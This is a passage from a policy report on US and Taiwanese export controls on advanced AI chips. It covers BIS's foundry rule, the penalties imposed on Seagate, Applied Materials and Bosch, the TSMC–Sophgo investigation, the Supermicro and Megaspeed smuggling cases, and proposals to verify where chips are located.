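On 6 August 2026 Moolenaar raised with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, his concern about foundries sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the rule's checks. He proposed that BIS issue short guidance, like that of 31 May, confirming that the worldwide licence requirement still applied to foundries. Alternatively, BIS could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies into § 744.23 of the EAR.

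BIS doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but three months later it did almost exactly what the second proposal described. Its November 2026 rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, it also adds a provision to § 744.23 that requires a licence for any destination when a chip falls under 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The foundry rule therefore no longer depends on a requirement that BIS has abandoned.

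The new rule goes further than Moolenaar asked, because it also withdraws the packaging routes. Besides China, this affects designers in the other countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A foundry must check where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and either location can disqualify the designer. None of this is apparent from the press release, in which BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure about remote access to chips in foreign data centres and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

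The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations between May 2025 and November 2026, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. A foundry that relied on this promise when making deliveries in that period has a good argument against a penalty, at least if its customer was what it seemed. The promise never covered shipments to a customer that was a front for a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a general lack of clarity in this period about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid. The new text may also change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

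### The 50 per cent ownership rule

BIS also tried to look past customers' names to their owners with a September 2025 rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule for a year that November (BIS 2025) and has apparently extended the suspension since.

The ownership rule probably matters less for proxy fabrication than it seems, because none of Sophgo's known owners was on the Entity List when TSMC took the orders. It would have been more useful against a new subsidiary that Huawei owned outright and BIS had not yet listed. Foundries already partly check the ownership of authorised designers, using a questionnaire that covers any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner on the Consolidated Screening List and has no 50% threshold.

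### Cost and lost orders

The foundry rule was partly a response to requests from the chip industry. BIS says that commenters on its earlier controls had often wanted more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the limits, and a fixed transistor count is much easier to apply than a general duty to be suspicious. The industry still had questions about the rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) has a part on the foundry provisions.

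One objection to the rule is the paperwork. BIS expected it to add 375 licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which is hard to believe if a foundry is comparing a customer's claims with its corporate filings and checking where its website is hosted. But even ten times as many hours would be the work of about two full-time employees across the whole industry, which would cost far less than the penalty TSMC may face over Sophgo.

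Foundries might also worry about customers' trade secrets, since their contracts can forbid them from analysing a design. The rough count avoids this problem because it needs only the die's area and the foundry's own process data. The foundry needs the design file only when a chip is borderline.

Lost business is a more serious cost. BIS argued in 2025 that foundries get the vast majority of their revenue from designers in the eligible countries, who could keep ordering without a licence. That was a reasonable answer at the time, because even Chinese designers could still order ordinary chips if the foundry or an approved company packaged them.

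An industry source told Nikkei Asia, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the November 2026 rule would delay shipments to many developers worldwide and hurt start-ups in Asia. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. They can apply for approval, but BIS postponed its own deadline in April, partly because it needed longer to process applications. It estimated then that the extension would add only about 20 approved designers.

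The supporters' best reply is that a front company can use any exception, and that BIS can't tell in advance which small designer in Singapore is the next PowerAIR. That justifies closing the datasheet route to unvetted designers. It is a weaker argument for closing the packaging routes, where the evidence comes from the foundry or from a company that BIS has approved. If TSMC packages a phone processor with 19 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, it knows that the chip is not an Ascend. BIS could have kept the packaging routes open for chips without that memory. This would have blocked the cut-down AI die just as well, and the foundries would have lost far fewer legitimate orders.

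## Penalties: Seagate, Applied Materials, Bosch and TSMC

No company is publicly known to have paid a fine over proxy fabrication. The best guide to what TSMC might owe for the Sophgo order is the penalties BIS has imposed on Seagate, Applied Materials and Bosch for supplying Huawei or SMIC. All three knew who their customer was, and were penalized because they had decided that US law didn't cover their goods.

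### What the law allows

For a civil violation, BIS can fine a company up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of wafers, twice the value is nearly always greater. The value is the price the customer paid, so a supplier that made a 15% profit on a sale could be fined about thirteen times that profit.

A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A general federal statute lets a court fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the crime, so a company with large sales could be fined more than $1 million.

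BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from buying, selling or servicing anything subject to the EAR. This would be much worse for a foundry than any fine, because the foundry could no longer get parts or repairs for its American machines. BIS usually suspends the order for as long as the company complies with the rules.

### Seagate, 2023

In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, a Californian hard drive maker, $300 million. BIS called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The charges covered 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, in which BIS said Seagate sent Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion.

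The case rested on the foreign direct product rule. Seagate's plants outside the United States contained equipment based on US technology, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023), so even ordinary hard drives made there fell under the EAR when Huawei was the buyer.

Seagate's competitors had read the rule differently and stopped selling to Huawei, which left Seagate as Huawei's only supplier of drives, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine* (2023). Seagate gained business because its competitors obeyed the rule. It also gave Huawei credit lines of more than $1 billion (Arnold & Porter, 2023).

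Before it settled, Seagate told BIS that its drives weren't subject to the EAR, and Export Compliance Daily found the same position in an October 2022 company filing. In the settlement, Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted audits and a five-year suspended denial order, so no judge considered how much US technology a factory must use before everything it makes falls under US law.

The maximum fine was about $2.2 billion, more than seven times what Seagate paid. BIS instead emphasised that the fine was over twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales, which puts that estimate below $150 million. The fine was probably also lower because this was the first big case under the Huawei rule and BIS had a reason to avoid a fight over it. Seagate was losing money in 2023 too, and would have struggled to pay $2.2 billion.

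### Applied Materials, February 2026

Applied Materials, another California company, makes machines for chip factories. Its case concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how the silicon conducts electricity. The company built them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and SMIC was a major customer.

On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to send SMIC such equipment, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials applied for licences and, while it waited, sped up a plan it had been discussing since the spring. It would start building each machine in Gloucester, ship the half-finished modules and remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary, finish and test the machine there, and send it on to SMIC. The day after the letter, a manager wrote that the company needed to go into "hyper drive" on Korea,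 according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea made the machines Korean. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs-law test for an import's country of origin, and looked mainly at the hours of labour in the Korean stage. The EAR does not contain that test. If the machines had been foreign-made, the EAR would have covered them only when controlled American content exceeded a certain share of their value, and the company thought they were below that share.

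BIS replied that the machines had remained of US origin throughout. Production began in Massachusetts in response to an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts, including foreign-made ones, came from there. The case therefore rests on US origin, the oldest basis for jurisdiction in the EAR, rather than on the foreign direct product rule. It is also the least controversial of the settlements, because the complaint that US law reaches into foreign factories hardly applies to a machine from Massachusetts.

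BIS counted 54 completed shipments by Applied Materials worth $118,450,150 and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. It fined the company $252,500,300, exactly double that total, and confirmed that this was the most the statute allowed. Applied Materials must also carry out two audits and is under a three-year suspended denial order. The staff and senior executives responsible have left the company.

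BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law, but still imposed the maximum penalty. A lawyer quoted by Kharon, a sanctions research firm, pointed to the scale of the shipments and the size of the company. The facts in the order suggest further reasons. Applied Materials used the Korean route only for SMIC, while it was asking BIS for licences to send the same kind of machine directly. The order doesn't record a voluntary disclosure, or that anyone asked BIS whether the Korean route needed a licence, as someone who honestly thought it didn't might have done.

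The company also had a commercial motive. It expected to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales if SMIC went elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. The maximum fine was a quarter of the larger figure. The company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without taking action, according to Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*.

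### Bosch, June 2026

Bosch, the German engineering group, paid much less for a violation that lasted longer. Two of its German subsidiaries sold Huawei $72,369,361 of goods between September 2020 and September 2024. About $1.9 million of this was security software for vehicles, and the rest was small motion and pressure sensors for phones, wearables and cars.

The legal theory is the foreign direct product rule, at its most stretched. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) sets out three versions of it:

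- Nine sensor models contained parts that Bosch made in Germany on machines from another non-American company. Those machines, which grow thin layers of silicon on a wafer, were themselves the direct product of US technology.
- Two models contained a chip that an outside manufacturer made for Bosch on equipment of the same kind.
- Bosch tested the software on foreign-made microcontrollers, which were also the direct product of US technology or software. BIS treated them as a "major component" of the "plant" that produced the software.

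Under the software theory, a German program written for a Chinese customer can need an American licence because of the chips on the test bench. Bosch's staff had concluded that the rule didn't cover software. Like Seagate, Bosch settled and admitted the conduct, so this reading is also untested in court.

Bosch's sensor sales broke the rule because of one email. On 25 August 2020, a week after the rule changed, a compliance employee in Germany advised that products with less than 25% American content were unaffected. The employee had confused the content threshold with a separate rule about the machines used to make a product. Bosch, with more than 400,000 employees, had about two people in the United States advising on US export controls, and one of them also worked on customs.

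Suppliers repeatedly told Bosch that it had misread the rule. Within two weeks of the email, a packaging company wrote that Bosch should assume the rule applied, and it followed up when it got a vague answer. In 2021 the maker of the silicon machines asked Bosch to certify that it wouldn't use them for Huawei, and Bosch staff signed. In 2023 a prospective supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei without a licence, citing the foreign direct product rule and mentioning the Seagate fine as background. The head of the sensor subsidiary then decided that this supplier was unsuitable. Some employees who signed such certificates later said they hadn't known that the phrase "footnote 1 designation" meant Huawei.

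Bosch was fined $36,184,680, half the value of the sales and a quarter of the maximum. Holland & Knight (2026) attributes the lenient outcome to Bosch's voluntary disclosure and cooperation. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and its *National Security Division Announces First Declination* describes this as the division's first declination under a new department-wide policy for companies. Bosch made more than $11.4 million in profit on the sales, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*, so the fine was more than three times its profit.

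### Why the fines differ so much

| Company | Value of sales | Maximum civil fine | Fine | Share of maximum | Basis of US jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1,105 million | $2,209 million | $300 million | 14% | Foreign direct product rule |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $253 million | $253 million | 100% | US origin |
| Bosch | $72 million | $145 million | $36 million | 25% | Foreign direct product rule |

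The two fines from 2026 are consistent with BIS's penalty guidelines, which it revised in September 2024. Under the guidelines, the starting penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", a judgement based on factors such as wilfulness, management involvement and harm. For a disclosed case that isn't egregious, the starting penalty is up to half the value of the transactions, and Bosch paid exactly half. For an undisclosed egregious case, it is up to the statutory maximum, which is what Applied Materials paid.

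Seagate fits this pattern less well. At Bosch's rate, BIS would have fined it $552 million, and that rate reflected credit for coming forward, which Seagate hadn't earned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in March 2025 that the Trump administration would seek "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". Officials have since claimed that export control penalties are up 18-fold on the Biden years, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But Applied Materials and Bosch together paid $289 million, less than Seagate paid under Biden, so the claim must depend on other cases or on some narrower measure.

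Fines like these may not deter a company that weighs the likely penalty against the gain. The sales earned Bosch $11.4 million. Its penalty was $36 million, including $3.6 million in disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful profits) that it owed under its agreement with the Justice Department. A cynical supplier facing the same figures would expect to profit if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about one in three. At the maximum fine, the threshold would have been about one in thirteen. Bosch itself seems to have been confused rather than cynical, but the discount for disclosure does weaken deterrence.

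### TSMC: the investigation so far

In its first public statement, on 18 October 2024, TSMC promised to communicate with the authorities "as necessary", according to Fortune (2024). A Taiwanese official said the company had already alerted them about a week earlier.

The penalty of $1 billion or more that Reuters' sources mentioned in April 2025 is a maximum, not a forecast, calculated by doubling the value of about $500 million of wafers. A fine that large would be rare, but ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, agreed to pay $1 billion in 2018 after it broke an earlier settlement.

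Applying BIS's guidelines to $500 million of sales gives a wider range of starting points:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily disclosed | up to $250 million | up to $500 million |
| Not voluntarily disclosed | up to $500 million | up to $1 billion |

Credit for disclosure could therefore halve TSMC's penalty. Under the EAR, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if BIS receives it before the government has learned much the same thing from someone else and begun to investigate. If TechInsights or a buyer of its reports told the Commerce Department before TSMC did, TSMC might get credit for cooperation but not for disclosure. The public record doesn't show who reported first.

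The $500 million could also shrink. BIS's easiest argument is that the die was too powerful to send to any Chinese customer without a licence, whether or not TSMC knew about Huawei. But if the chip's links were slow enough to escape the limits in force until late 2023, the shipments before then broke the law only if TSMC knew they were for Huawei, and BIS would have to prove that it knew or leave them out.

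BIS normally begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and their value and gives it 30 days to respond, according to Claims Journal (2025). BIS had taken no public action against TSMC when that article appeared, and no charge, fine or closure of the case has become public since. TSMC mentioned the incident in its annual report for 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025), and again in its report for 2025.

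In the 2025 report, TSMC wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using the chips, and that it may be unable to verify the performance figures the controls depend on. It said it had been answering the authorities' requests for information and documents since October 2024, and warned investors that it could be found in violation if its customers' products needed a licence. The section on legal proceedings lists only a patent dispute as material, but the investigation may still be open. TSMC had sales of about $122 billion in 2025, so even a $1 billion fine would be about three days' revenue.

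More than two years have passed since TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, but a wait that long for a BIS penalty isn't unusual. BIS fined Seagate 19 months after its last charged shipment, Bosch after 21 months and Applied Materials after 43. BIS generally has five years from each violation to bring a civil case, so the deadline for shipments made in early 2023 would fall in early 2028. Companies under investigation often agree to extend the deadline, and some of the violations in the Bosch case were nearly six years old when BIS charged them.

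Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called the diversion "a huge concern" at his confirmation hearing in February 2025. At a House hearing in 2026, Representative Young Kim asked him about the roughly three million dies. According to the Taiwanese news report *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* (UDN), he replied that foundries break existing rules if they make advanced AI chips for Chinese front companies, that the United States can investigate them, and that there is no loophole. He also said his enforcement staff were overloaded, which may explain part of the delay.

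TSMC's importance to the administration may explain some of the rest. On 16 July 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) praised TSMC's plans to invest a total of $265 billion in the United States. There is no public evidence of a deal linking the investigation to the factories, but BIS is part of the same department, which would find it awkward to announce a record penalty against a company whose investment it was praising.

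### Whether to punish a foundry that was deceived

The Seagate, Applied Materials and Bosch cases give little guidance on how BIS treats a deceived company, because nobody lied to these three about the customer. The Bosch case does include a smaller version of TSMC's problem. An outside manufacturer made chips for Bosch's sensors, and Bosch's staff certified that such chips wouldn't go to Huawei, but they did. BIS fined Bosch, and its order contains no charge against the manufacturer. This precedent is of limited help to TSMC because the chips were restricted for different reasons. A sensor chip is restricted only when the seller knows it is for Huawei, and the manufacturer didn't know, whereas the Sophgo die was restricted because of its performance.

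One argument for fining TSMC is that it could have stopped the scheme. It was the only company outside the conspiracy that saw both the design and the size of the order, and Heim thinks the design alone should have made it refuse. TechSpot argues that Sophgo's well-known link to Bitmain should also have raised suspicions. A foundry that isn't fined when a customer lies also has little reason to look hard for lies, and TSMC earned about half a billion dollars from orders it didn't check closely.

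Fairness to the other companies is another reason to penalize TSMC. Applied Materials paid the maximum even though, by BIS's own account, it honestly misunderstood the law. Bosch reported itself and still paid half the value of the sales involved. If TSMC paid no penalty over an order nearly seven times as large as Bosch's sales, and for chips that matter far more to US security than phone sensors, suppliers would reasonably conclude that BIS goes easy on companies it can't do without.

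However, BIS depends on foundries to find these schemes. Only TSMC could search its own orders for a matching design, and its later review of its customers found PowerAIR without a teardown. If searching leads to a billion-dollar penalty, the next foundry that hears a rumour has an incentive to search slowly or not at all. Deliberate avoidance counts as knowledge under the EAR, but BIS would find it very hard to prove that a company failed to start an investigation.

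BIS's own rules also contributed to the problem because until 2025 they let foundries rely on a customer's figures. A large fine for trusting the customer in 2023 would hold TSMC to a standard that BIS wrote in 2025. The fine would also fall on the company that was deceived, since Huawei and Sophgo are out of reach.

The argument about reporting seems the strongest of these, but it supports reducing the penalty, not waiving it. BIS fined Bosch several times its profit and still rewarded it for coming forward. The same treatment would cost TSMC up to $250 million, which is arguably the right order of magnitude. It would take back much of what TSMC earned on the wafers, and a foundry deciding whether to report a customer like Sophgo could see that staying silent would risk a fine four times as large. The penalty would work much better if BIS explained its reasoning publicly, because other foundries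 can't currently tell whether TSMC's report helped it.

### Taiwan's own penalties

TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, where the government can search offices and question employees without the disputes over jurisdiction that BIS faces abroad. TSMC reported the diversion to both the Taiwanese and US governments, but Taiwan doesn't appear to have penalised anyone for it.

When TSMC was filling Sophgo's orders, neither Sophgo nor Huawei was on Taiwan's list of restricted foreign organisations. Taiwan's International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, eight months after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. They were among about 600 additions, which also included organisations in Russia, Iran and Pakistan. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send these organisations "strategic high-tech commodities", Taiwan's term for goods with possible military uses.

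The listing brought Taiwanese law closer to the American position but changed little for TSMC, which had ended its open sales to Huawei in 2020. Like the Entity List, it can miss front companies, but it gives Taiwan's government a clearer basis for acting against local firms that knowingly help Huawei.

Taiwan's penalties have been small by American standards. Its Foreign Trade Act provides for up to five years in prison for unlicensed exports to "restricted areas", but China has counted as one only for certain goods, mainly chipmaking equipment. For other unlicensed exports of strategic goods, the authorities can fine a company up to NT$3 million (about $100,000), which is 0.02% of what Sophgo is thought to have paid TSMC. They can also suspend a company's right to import and export for between a month and a year. A suspension would be devastating for TSMC, so it is hard to imagine the authorities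 imposing one.

In October 2026 Taiwan's government proposed criminal penalties. The threat of prison would matter most to the people who run small trading and design firms, because they can treat a $100,000 fine as a business expense. The effect on TSMC would depend on whether the offence required intent, because a foundry that believed its customer would not have intended to break the law.

Washington has been pushing in the same direction. The two governments' 2026 trade agreement sets up a framework for aligning their export controls, according to TechInsights' *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Closer alignment would especially help with front companies. BIS can add a shell company in Taipei to a list, but Taiwanese prosecutors can seize its records and find out who was paying it.

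## Supermicro and Megaspeed: smuggling finished chips

American prosecutors have had more success against the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips than against proxy fabrication. No charges over Sophgo's order are public, whereas the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged with chip smuggling in six investigations under the current Trump administration. The two largest known smuggling cases involve Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centres. One defendant in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors have announced no charges over Megaspeed.

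### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the authorities call a "fixer". The servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026). iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* describes the alleged scheme, which went roughly like this:

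1. Brokers found customers in China. Liaw and Chang worked with them and told executives at a Southeast Asian company what to order from Supermicro.
2. The company ordered the servers as if for itself, with false paperwork to match.
3. Supermicro assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through its facilities in Taiwan.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
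5. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to inspect, they found thousands of dummy servers that didn't work.

The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to the indictment cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

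Prosecutors did not name the intermediary. Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. OBON bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in that period (The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026)).

The $2.5 billion is the value of what the intermediary bought, though press reports often give it as the amount smuggled. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, prosecutors specifically allege only that $510 million of servers reached China, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there, so Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

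Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 in a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. According to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026), he admitted four counts: conspiring to evade export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the US government, and obstructing justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part or how many servers got through.

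Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the men broke its rules and that its current senior leaders did not know. It may still face charges, because American law can hold a company responsible for crimes its executives commit on its behalf.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The remaining 50,000 or so, more than a third, are unaccounted for.

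A gap like this is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of a crime. Some chips could have been in transit, in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed could have sold some to another lawful buyer in the region. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

Thairath Online reported that Megaspeed's imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, and that the company did not explain where the money came from. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traced a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies all the allegations and says it operates legally.

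The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, to the Entity List.

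Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* cites corporate records showing that a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia pledged equipment to Apex in 2024 as security for contractual obligations. The pledge would be consistent with Alibaba paying in advance to use computers in Malaysia, which could have been legal until BIS restricted remote access in November 2026. So even if a Chinese customer financed Megaspeed, that would not by itself show that chips went to China.

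In November 2026 the case also became a scandal over a reported affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The reported affair and the spying question do not establish where the 50,000 chips are.

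### How US law reaches an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan

The simplest legal basis is that the item left the United States. Supermicro built its servers there, so they were subject to the EAR wherever they went afterwards, even though TSMC had made the processors. BIS used the same basis against Applied Materials.

An Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so the US government relies on § 734.9(h), the same direct product rule that covers Huawei's Ascend dies. Nvidia has had little reason to dispute this, since it is an American company and applies for licences itself.

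Until November 2026 a supplier could generally send these chips to a genuine Thai or Malaysian company without a licence. But if the seller knew the servers were going on to China, the sale needed a licence from the start. If only the buyer knew, the buyer broke the law by sending them on.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the goods needed a licence to go to China, that nobody had one, and that the defendant acted wilfully (roughly, knowing it was illegal). The main charge against Liaw is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Because a conspiracy is an agreement, prosecutors can win without proving that most of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. In the Megaspeed case, they would need shipping papers, messages, a witness or other evidence that someone sent chips to a barred destination or agreed to do so, not just an unexplained shortfall.

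Nvidia's own liability for what its resellers do depends on "knowledge", as Avellar and Grunewald explain, the same standard that applies to foundries under the Huawei rule. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON's purchases were a red flag because it didn't have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space that the servers would need. That figure looks about right, since Epoch AI estimates that OBON bought roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which would draw about 120 megawatts at typical power ratings. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. A start-up can order equipment before its building is ready, but $2.5 billion is a lot to spend on equipment it can't yet use.

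### What a smuggler has to keep hidden

In the Supermicro case, the alleged lie was about where the servers would end up, whereas Sophgo is thought to have misled TSMC about the chip itself. This difference matters most after delivery. OBON had to keep pretending that it still had the servers, so the conspirators allegedly built thousands of replicas. Sophgo didn't have to show anyone the dies, because design firms sell their chips to others and TSMC would not have expected to find them in a particular building a year later.

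A smuggler also depends on a product that another company controls. Nvidia's chips carry serial numbers and built-in cryptographic keys, and Nvidia argues that smuggled servers get no official support or software updates, Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Huawei, by contrast, writes the software for its Ascend processors and repairs them, whoever made the dies. But a smuggler can buy small quantities from many resellers, while a front company has to persuade one of very few foundries to make a new chip.

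### Counts, customs data and records in China

Checking documents is the cheapest method. An auditor can trace a sample of serial numbers through invoices, airway bills and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge the documents.

An on-site count is more reliable if the inspectors have a list of what should be there. BIS can compile one from export filings, but most data centres don't have to keep inventory logs for it. The Supermicro case suggests that inspectors should also switch machines on and check the stickers for tampering, since thousands of dummies look convincing from a distance. It would be cheaper to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves very little time to retrieve a chip from China. Data centres already replace some failed processors every year,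 so removing a few more would not be much trouble.

C4ADS used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found, in Chinese government procurement records, that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts. These amounts are tiny beside the Supermicro case, but procurement records identify the Chinese buyers, which a shortfall in Malaysia can't do.

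Some smuggling is visible because dealing in these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and reporters can call them. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in a July 2024 investigation and spoke to 25 of them, according to Epoch AI. Informants and defendants can provide information that dealers won't. In an earlier case involving a company called Hao Global, the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China comes from a plea deal.

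Nobody knows how many diverted chips all these methods miss. Epoch AI's central guess is that they detect about a quarter, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch did not measure this rate but estimated it partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The BIS rule of November 2026 may help by requiring a check before chips are delivered. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, unless both the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent and the supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS would have to approve sales to a company like OBON before the first delivery. The company could lie in the application, but BIS could at least ask for the building's location.

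### Location checks built into chips

A more ambitious idea is to use the chip itself to verify its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary internet traffic is often slow.

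Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. The check works only after someone installs and connects the chip, so it can't detect a warehouse theft until the chip fails to check in. Nvidia's current service is also voluntary, and the operator can turn it off.

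The difficulty is deciding how slow a reply can be before it counts as a failure. If the checker allows for delays in honest traffic, a smuggler can run a fast private cable from China to an approved site and hide the extra distance within the allowance. *5G CATS* proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the processor, so the signal bypasses the owner's computer. In simulations this cut the variation in honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, which would still hide about 260 kilometres of cable. The chip would also need a fresh permit after each check and would stop computing without one. But the design requires a private 5G cell at every data centre, and nobody has built it.

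Congress is close to requiring something simpler. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The options include timed location checks and, according to a July draft from the House Rules Committee (2025), periodic audits and certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which owners can prepare for if they can predict them, and the Supermicro dummies support this objection.

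The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval the tracking bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the tracking bill will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

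### Which methods could expose a front company's order

Location checks would be useless against proxy fabrication because the chip's designer has to be willing to build them in, and Huawei has no reason to put an American tracking system in an Ascend processor. On-site counts and return requests wouldn't work either, because there is no approved data centre where the chips are supposed to be. The closest equivalent would be to count dies at the packaging company and compare the total with the finished products the customer sells. That could work in Taiwan or Malaysia, but not in China, where Sophgo's dies went.

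Customs data might give a hint, because an order as large as Sophgo's stands out. But the records don't show whose design is on a wafer, and Chinese companies were legally importing many wafers and chips from Taiwan at the time.

Chinese procurement records are more useful for detecting smuggling than proxy fabrication. A contract for one H100 may be a sign of a crime, but institutions in China can buy Huawei's Ascend processors openly, so a contract for even a thousand of them is not. If the records showed that Huawei was selling far more processors than Chinese factories could make, investigators would have a reason to look for another source, but they would need a reliable estimate of SMIC's output to be confident.

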